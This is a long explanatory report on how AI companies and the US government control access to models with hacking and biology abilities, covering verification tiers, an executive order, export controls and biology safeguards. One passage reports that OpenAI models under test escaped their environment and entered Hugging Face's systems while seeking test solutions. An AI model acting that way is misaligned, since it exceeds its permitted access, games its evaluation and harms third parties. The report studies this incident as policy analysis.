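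The top level now gives users a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber succeeded at 48.5% of the tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a given flaw in a remote target, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber also beats Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Letting the wrong person into Red in November was therefore a more serious mistake than giving them GPT-5.5-Cyber in May would have been.

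### One researcher's application

Suppose the researcher from the opening case, who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable, works alone and applies to OpenAI. She can apply only for Blue, because OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. She must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.

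Before OpenAI will check her identity, she has to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security and register two ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. The other can be a passkey stored on her phone or in a password manager. OpenAI doesn't accept two particular models of key. The company first announced this requirement for September 1 and later gave existing members until October 1.

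Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI next verifies the applicant's identity through a company called Persona. Persona looks at a government identity document and runs know-your-customer checks, the kind banks use to identify new clients. OpenAI also considers other signals, such as whether the applicant's device appears secure.

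The researcher must also have an acceptable purpose. OpenAI considers her intended use, the risk, and her ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". She must accept a policy against cyber abuse and may use the model only on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI denies access by default, but it gives no target for how long a decision should take. OpenAI says that the identity check may be quick, but that the rest depends on the review and on setting up access. A researcher who has found a flaw that attackers might also find can't tell from OpenAI's rules whether to wait for approval or finish the work by hand.

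After OpenAI approves a user, she still has to turn on a Daybreak switch in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, before anything changes. The switch is off by default, which keeps the standard safeguards in place during her other work. But an approved user who forgets to turn it on will see the same refusals as before and may think the approval has failed.

Blue may well be enough for her. In the May example, GPT-5.5 produced an exploit for a published flaw at the access level that later became Blue. Anthropic's rules would have required her to belong to an organisation to develop one. If she needs to chain several flaws together or test a client's live system, the August figures suggest that the model will nearly always refuse.

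OpenAI continues to monitor users after approving them. Some system-level safeguards can still block or slow a request, or send it to another model, and the model may refuse. Before the programme began, OpenAI said its enforcement combined automated and human review, and considered how severe the activity was and whether the user had done it before.

She can also lose her access without doing anything suspicious. If she turns off Advanced Account Security, removes her only qualifying key or lets her plan lapse, her account can go back to ordinary ChatGPT access, though she keeps her chats. Restoring the setting after a security lapse doesn't restore Daybreak. She has to repeat the identity check and wait for a new review, which she may not pass.

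### How an organisation's route differs

A company applies once for both the API and OpenAI's own apps. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. On the form, OpenAI asks for the professional purpose and whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. It may also ask about the company's security expertise and which accounts it plans to use. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

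OpenAI vets the company, and the company decides which employees get access. Employees may not need to go through Persona individually. An administrator turns Daybreak on for specific roles or projects, and OpenAI advises leaving it off for everyone else. In May, organisations could avoid the security requirement for individual users by attesting that their own sign-on system resisted phishing, meaning a fake login page couldn't capture what an attacker needs to get in.

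GPT-6 Cyber has stricter conditions. A Red organisation needs approval for that specific model, and OpenAI verifies its security setup first. API requests must come from approved network addresses. Some customers have arranged for OpenAI not to keep their data, which makes misuse harder to review afterwards. These customers must set up a safeguard called Private Safety Processing before they can use the model.

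Ordinary members may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. Axios reports that a separate partner programme allows companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to do so. This brings the models to businesses that would never apply for access themselves, but it also means that OpenAI relies partly on the partner to know who the final user is. In April, OpenAI warned that it might know less about who was using its models, and why, when access ran through another company's platform.

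### Stolen accounts, insiders and dishonest members

An identity check establishes that an account belonged to a particular person on the day of the check. The security key is meant to ensure that the same person is still using the account, and it works well against the most common kind of theft. A thief who tricks a researcher into typing her password on a fake website still can't sign in without the key. OpenAI's support staff can't reset her password or remove the protection either, so the thief gains nothing by impersonating her on the phone. These protections also mean that an honest but careless member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good.

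The key is less useful once she has signed in, because someone who controls her computer can send requests as her. API access has a different weakness, because a program identifies itself to OpenAI with an API key, a string of text that anyone can copy. The approved list of network addresses helps, because a thief would also have to get into the organisation's network. OpenAI describes this check for GPT-6 Cyber, so a stolen key for a lower level may be easier to use.

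These controls don't stop an insider. An employee of a Red organisation who wants to attack a former employer has a valid account, uses the right network and works for a company that OpenAI has approved. His current employer could have kept him off the list of users, but only if it had some reason to distrust him. Otherwise, OpenAI has to recognise from his requests that he isn't authorised to attack the target.

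This is difficult because approval covers the person or company, but whether an attack is a crime depends on the target. In OpenAI's May example, the user asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to run an exploit on a live website and gave only its address, with no evidence that the owner had agreed. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the same announcement and said that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether they had authorisation. Its safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include monitoring for actions beyond what the user is allowed to do, according to Help Net Security. A model can check a target against a list the user supplies, but a dishonest user can include systems they have no permission to test.

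The levels limit the damage from verified people with bad intentions. Someone who passes the individual check gets Blue, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue refused 98% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. They still get some help with finding flaws and with exploits for published ones, but OpenAI knows their name, which should deter anyone who expects an investigation. It won't deter a person who uses a borrowed identity or lives where the police won't pursue them. A mistaken approval would do the most harm at the Red level. When the security company Dragos put a model on a mock power plant and told it almost nothing, the model found two unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective equipment.

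OpenAI concedes that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and it relies on them only in combination with its other safeguards. It seems right to judge them as part of that combination. An identity check excludes anonymous users and makes the others traceable, but it can't distinguish a security tester from a criminal if both have real passports and plausible jobs.

Harm can also occur when the user is honest. Shivam recounts in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* how OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment in the summer and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced cyber refusals, and the models were looking for the solutions to the test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and verifying the testers' identities would have made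 no difference. An honest Daybreak member also uses models with reduced refusals and could in principle cause a similar incident by accident.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. In a test with a tempting service outside those limits, the model left the service alone in 99.93% of runs, and in all of them when it also had safety instructions. The 99.93% rate still means seven violations in 10,000 runs, which could matter for a tool that thousands of people leave running. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the training also included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so good results on a similar test are weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a related warning about the earlier model,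 that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Broad verification or a chosen group

OpenAI defends its approach partly on grounds of fairness. In April it wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it could automate over time. It didn't name Anthropic, but Anthropic's Project Glasswing, then a week old, had chosen its members centrally. A hospital's only security employee, for example, could apply to OpenAI through a form but had no obvious way into Glasswing.

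The other part is that defenders have limited time. In February, OpenAI expected that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, some of them open-weight. If attackers are going to have such models anyway, a slow selection process leaves the defenders it excludes with less time to make repairs. Anthropic expected the same but gave early access to the organisations whose software matters most.

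The two models had similar abilities, so the difference in access was mainly the companies' choice. Axios reports in *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) that GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's simulated company attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. OpenAI trusted its safeguards enough to sell GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic didn't yet have that confidence in its safeguards.

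A broad programme will admit more dishonest people simply because it admits more people. If one verified person in a thousand has bad intentions, a programme with 5,000 individual members contains about five of them, and checking documents more carefully won't reduce that number much. Glasswing has only 50 members to vet, but each is an organisation that may give the model to dozens of employees, so the programme doesn't necessarily have fewer people to trust.

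One fault in an automated system can affect many users at once, as OpenAI's verification fault did. A human reviewer with poor judgement would make more scattered mistakes, which might be harder to find.

In practice, OpenAI follows its own principle at the lower access levels, but its approach at the highest levels is closer to Anthropic's. About 30 partners received the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and selected Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber first. Deciding whether an applicant would strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem also requires judgement, because a computer cannot check it objectively. Anthropic has moved in the other direction and has accepted independent researchers at its lowest level since October. Both companies now give many verified people access to moderate capabilities and choose a few organisations to receive the strongest ones.

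That arrangement is easier to defend than either company's original position. Admitting the wrong person to Blue does limited harm because the model still refuses most advanced work, so cheap, automated checks make sense there. At the Red level, one dishonest user could do great damage, so it's reasonable for a person to review each applicant. The case for Blue is weaker if it gives honest users too little, and The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers think it does, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed while defenders on Blue still run into refusals.

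### What a refused user can do

A user without approval whose request is blocked can rephrase it or apply to Daybreak. For approved users, many unexpected refusals come from the switch, the account or the model, so they should check these first. On Blue, changing from Astra to GPT-6 Sol may resolve the refusal. If a clearly defensive request still fails, the user can send OpenAI support the error message and a short description of the task, leaving out passwords and the names of targets.

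An applicant who fails the identity check may get another attempt, but OpenAI says that its support staff can't override the result, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. If a researcher fails because Persona misreads her document or an old record has her under a different name, she won't learn which it was, so she can't correct the error and may well fail again with the same document. Applicants in regions where OpenAI doesn't offer the programme can't be approved.

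Her best remaining option may be to get access through an employer or client, since OpenAI verifies organisations separately and the organisation can then add her as a user. That would also get her closer to Red. It wouldn't help a researcher who works alone by choice or a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

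## The US government's 30-day review and the June 2026 restrictions

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to show such models to the government before releasing them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had already released, using export law instead of the order. People have disagreed since then about whether a developer can decline the invitation in practice.

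### What section 3 provides

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to create a test and a review process.

The classified test measures a model's hacking abilities. A model that reaches a set threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored.

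The review is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get the model early. Another part of the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might need covered models.

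Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order never defines a covered frontier model. It also lists ways a dangerous model could escape review, each a false negative: a major developer may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review period may be too short to find the risks. A model that is dangerous only in biology would also escape, because the threshold covers only hacking.

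### How the 30 days run

Under the order, the 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come long before any public release. Many reports instead describe the period as a review before public release. Examples are S&P Global (2026) and *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

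The difference can be large. Fable 5 reached the public 63 days after Anthropic's first partners got Mythos Preview. A developer that staged a single model the same way could give the government access 30 days before its partners and 93 days before the public. If a developer plans to release a model straight to the public, as OpenAI was planning to do with GPT-5.6 that month, there is no partner release date to count from.

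The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so the order doesn't create a fixed delay. A developer that gave officials two days would still comply with the text. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day period. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the administration shortened it after lobbying.

The order doesn't specify what happens if officials haven't finished by day 30. It gives them no extension and doesn't require their approval, so the developer may go ahead. This resembles the default-allow rule for gun sales but is weaker, because a gun dealer who gets a refusal within three business days has to stop the sale. The order doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model even if officials tell it within 30 days that the model is dangerous. Officials would have to persuade the company or find another law.

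The rule that lets undecided models through is also hardest to defend for the models it applies to. Only covered models reach the 30-day stage, so the share of dangerous cases is presumably higher than among new models in general. Suppose one covered model in ten is too dangerous to release as planned. Letting undecided models through then does less expected harm than holding them only if a bad release does less than nine times the damage of a needless wait. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a needless wait for a product with millions of users is expensive, but a major break-in at a power company could easily cost more than nine times as much.

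### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone.

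Over the next four weeks, the government's decisions affected three models:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Selected users | Not released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| June 26 | Nobody | Some US partners | About 20 customers |
| July 1 | Public | Export controls lifted | About 20 customers |
| July 8 | Public | Export controls lifted | Cleared for broad launch |

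Mythos 5 was the first model to become available again. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention an exemption for Fable 5.

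The government therefore restored the version with fewer safeguards while the public version stayed offline. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They could look at a list of Mythos partners, but anyone could open a Fable account.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic also promised pre-release access for government testers, fast sharing of information about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and computing power for joint research. Early government access is voluntary under the order, but it had become part of a deal to get a product back on sale.

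Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter has no criteria for deciding when either has happened.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually stop a company from sending a product or technical information abroad without a licence. Lutnick's notice was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

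He cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get an item. Mayer Brown says public reports of what the models can do give that concern a factual basis. But the letter covered foreigners from every country, so Anthropic also needed a licence to serve users from countries the regulation isn't aimed at, such as Canada. The firm knows of no precedent for that.

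It is also doubtful that Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens in California. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's files. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was outside its rules. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

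Commerce's best reply is probably that letting someone use a model gives part of the technology away, because a rival can distill the model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models this way. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program from its object code, the form that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the US as an export. The analogy is good, but it is weaker if distillation turns out to be much easier.

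No court had settled whether the controls were lawful by the time they ended. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### The evidence against Fable 5

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company believed that the source was a report it had since read, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, says that the report was Amazon's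 and that it made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5.

Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. His claim is hard to verify, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

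Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave the government's fullest public defence in July, in testimony to a House committee reported by S&P Global. He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group elsewhere in the department. The Defense, State and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, had no formal part in the decision.

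If the government has good evidence, it hasn't published it. CAISI's view, as far as it is known, seems to favour Anthropic. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That description of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order to take the model away from foreigners. Officials may have feared that a foreign intelligence service would find a better jailbreak than Amazon's. But Anthropic had said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and someone will probably find one for its competitors' models too.

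On the public evidence, the June 12 order looks like a false positive. The Amazon report showed that Fable could do something undesirable, but the decision also required knowing whether Fable could do more than the models that would remain on sale. Officials have not said that they made this comparison before sending the letter.

Earlier cooperation hadn't protected Anthropic either. Before the launch, it had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A developer that takes part in the new review may therefore wonder how much a good result is worth if one later report can undo it in an evening.

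The history between Anthropic and the administration made some people suspect a motive other than security. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. That history is a reason to want the evidence published, but it doesn't show the evidence was a pretext. Two weeks later, the administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it was on better terms.

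### GPT-5.6 Sol's twenty customers

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and then, at the government's request, limited the June 26 release to a small group. The Associated Press reported that the group was roughly 20 customers and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending a list to asking permission for each name.

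OpenAI gave its own safety reason for the phased release, saying its model, Sol, might have unforeseen abilities when combined with other tools. It said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks and hadn't crossed the company's own risk threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default.

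The arrangement looked like an early version of the order's framework, which officials hadn't yet finished. The government had seen the model in advance, and a few trusted partners received it first. But OpenAI then waited for permission to release it more widely, although the order allows a developer to proceed without permission. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. During the 12-day wait, OpenAI was in effect under a default-deny rule with no deadline.

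OpenAI agreed to a request, and the export controls applied only to Anthropic's models. But when OpenAI agreed, its main competitor's best public model was still offline.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official had confirmed this without describing the framework's contents, and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

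Keeping the test itself secret is easy to justify. Developers who had the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments could learn what the NSA considers a serious attack. The same argument hardly applies to the procedure, because hackers gain nothing from knowing how long officials may take or how a company asks for a second review.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers arguably need the rules most, because a warning after release is too late for them.

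The White House still hadn't published the framework on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed questions outsiders couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and whether a participating developer may share its model with other governments. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since.

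On September 29, six technology companies signed a more widely publicised document, a one-page accord with the president that promises internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called this "self-policing". At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord doesn't replace the government's test or its 30-day period.

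### Voluntary cooperation or licensing in fact

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, also argues that the US now licenses AI models. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a new model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. He thinks the export controls on Anthropic threaten every other developer, and that OpenAI's wait for approval shows the threat worked.

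Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Officials have sometimes talked as if approval were required. Paubox quotes Lutnick as writing that Commerce and Anthropic had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

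The administration's case starts with the order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing and lets developers decline the review. Export control is an older power with a different purpose, keeping dangerous technology from foreign adversaries, and any president might need it in an emergency. Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the problem. OpenAI was free to refuse the request, and the White House describes its dealings with the developers as collaboration.

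Just Security adds a legal reason to take the disclaimer seriously. The president needs a statute to create a mandatory permit, and the order cites none, so courts would quickly have blocked one. Commerce's June letter matters because, unlike the order, it cited a statute, and it took the models offline in one evening. A court would only decide months later whether the statute allowed this, and a company can lose many customers in the meantime.

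The critics have the stronger argument about June. A review isn't meaningfully voluntary if the official who controls exports tells Congress what may happen to companies that avoid it. Their case that a lasting system exists is less certain, because it relies mainly on two models in one month, before the framework existed, and the public can't see how officials have used the framework since. But the threat has continued. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on "super intelligence", said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

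The word "licensing" may overstate how formal the process is, since a licensing office normally has published criteria, a form and a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. The libertarian Cato Institute similarly complains that no statute or fixed rule limits what the executive may demand. It fears that a future administration could punish a company for a model that administration considers "too woke". Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

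Early government review also has supporters, including some of these critics. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set by law. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the classified test as a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order, because the test can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, but criticizes the administration for stopping there and ruling out mandatory review.

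Chatham House, a British policy institute, doubts that a check just before release can do much, because by then the company has already built the model and its competitors are still building theirs. That criticism is fair, but hospitals and banks could still use the 30 days to repair flaws before the public gets the model.

### Contesting a wrong designation

The order provides no appeal for a developer that disputes the NSA's decision that its model is a covered frontier model. A developer might think the test was faulty, for example because the testers used a version without the safeguards that customers will get. It can raise this with officials, since the framework is meant to let companies discuss whether a model qualifies, but the order doesn't require the NSA to reply or reconsider. The framework may contain an appeal procedure that isn't public.

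Challenging the designation in court would be difficult. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so the developer would need some other law to sue under. It would probably also have to show that the designation had harmed it. On paper the designation does no harm, because it imposes no duties and the company may still release the model. The harm comes from what might follow the release.

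A developer also can't easily find a record error in a classified test. If officials share only the result, the developer can't tell whether the model really passed or someone misread a log. False negatives may be even harder to notice, because a company whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has little reason to complain. The mistake may come to light only after an attack. While the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone counts either kind of error.

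An export letter has more serious effects, and the remedies are hardly better. Spencer Fane points out that the June 30 letter does not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal if Commerce reimposes the controls. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with a cabinet secretary and training a new classifier within three weeks, and a small developer might not be able to do either. The customers who lost access to Fable had no part in those talks, and a lawsuit like Legion LegalTech's was one of the few ways they could object.

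At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests a remedy within existing export law. Once Commerce knows which technical features concern it, the department could publish them in a temporary category of its control list. Every developer could then compare its model with the same threshold before release, and could cite the published text if Commerce made a mistake.

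## Access to biological capabilities

The 30-day review covers only models with strong hacking abilities. In biology, the AI companies have mostly decided for themselves whom to trust with access. The government's newest rules apply later, when a laboratory orders DNA.

### Why biology needs different restrictions

Delaying the release of a hacking model gives defenders time to fix their software, but there is no comparable way to protect people from a disease. Vaccines take much longer to develop than software updates, and developers have to know which disease to prepare for. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in the journal Science. That work takes years, so keeping a biological model private for an extra month would mostly postpone the danger by a month.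 It makes more sense to restrict the dangerous capability indefinitely and exempt the scientists who need it.

Even with a written plan for making a pathogen, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a hacker can use working exploit code immediately. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, AI models gave novices no clear advantage at laboratory work. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Part of the protection therefore came from the models' mistakes, which newer models may not make.

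Legitimate users also differ in how easily they can meet access requirements. A bank that wants Mythos has a security department to fill in the forms and control who logs in, while a university laboratory may consist of a professor and five students who have never done that work.

### What the general models block

Anthropic introduced stricter biology safeguards in May 2025, before it knew whether it needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that the company couldn't rule out that its new model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, though it wasn't claiming the model was dangerous. By August 2026 Anthropic was more certain, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find anywhere else.

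Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and on August 7 reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Fable could now explain a blood test or help a doctor with more clinical tasks. If the update let through only harmless requests, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were false positives. Anthropic had expected many false positives and accepted them because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

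The 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate.

Fable 5 also continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. For example, developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes a victim's blood pressure crash. A more accurate classifier won't help a harmless virologist, who needs an exemption because Anthropic intends to block her subject.

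OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, describes a two-step check. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answer belongs to a prohibited category. OpenAI admits in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", but it doesn't say how many researchers are affected or how often.

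### How a scientist gets an exemption

In 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its biology classifiers after checking by hand that they were legitimate, followed the relevant rules and could keep information secure. It later turned this exemption into a separate version of the model, Mythos 5, and put the biology blocks on Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026 system card). The successor, Mythos 5.1, had safeguards designed to support life sciences work (Anthropic, *Made with Fable 5.1*), but only certain US organisations could get it at first (eWeek, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program.

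OpenAI has one programme for using its general models in biology and another for GPT-Rosalind, a model it built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate access route for American universities.

| Programme | What it gives | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | General models for biological work | Organisations |
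| GPT-Rosalind trusted access (OpenAI) | The specialised model | Eligible organisations |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (OpenAI) | The specialised model | Laboratories at US universities |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It must also cover certain legal costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and harms a third party.

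A drug company probably meets most of these conditions already. A professor with five students has to find someone at her university to take responsibility for insider threats, and a lawyer to approve the terms, before she can use the model. The conditions address a real danger, because a trained biologist with a laboratory is better placed to misuse the answers than a novice. But they measure how well an institution is administered, so small, honest laboratories may fail them for administrative reasons alone.

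A laboratory can also lose access because of errors in its records. Under OpenAI's terms, a laboratory commits a material breach if it fails to give written notice of a change to the information on the form, even if the only change is that the named contact has left. OpenAI can then suspend access at its sole discretion.

According to OpenAI's *Request access*, staff review applications for GPT-Rosalind, and an institution they turn down "may be eligible for future access". OpenAI gives no deadline for a decision and no approval rate. Anthropic has given more information about its controls on hacking. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Opus 5.5 in which the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at hacking tasks when the user had no approval, 46 at the lowest access level and none at the next. A similar test for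 biology would help biologists judge whether approval was worth the paperwork, but neither company appears to have published one or said how many biologists it refuses.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Unlike chatbots, which learn mainly from text, *biological design models* learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones, such as one for a protein that sticks to a tumour cell. In a 2025 preprint, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo, a family of these models, to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The result shows that these models can design more than single proteins.

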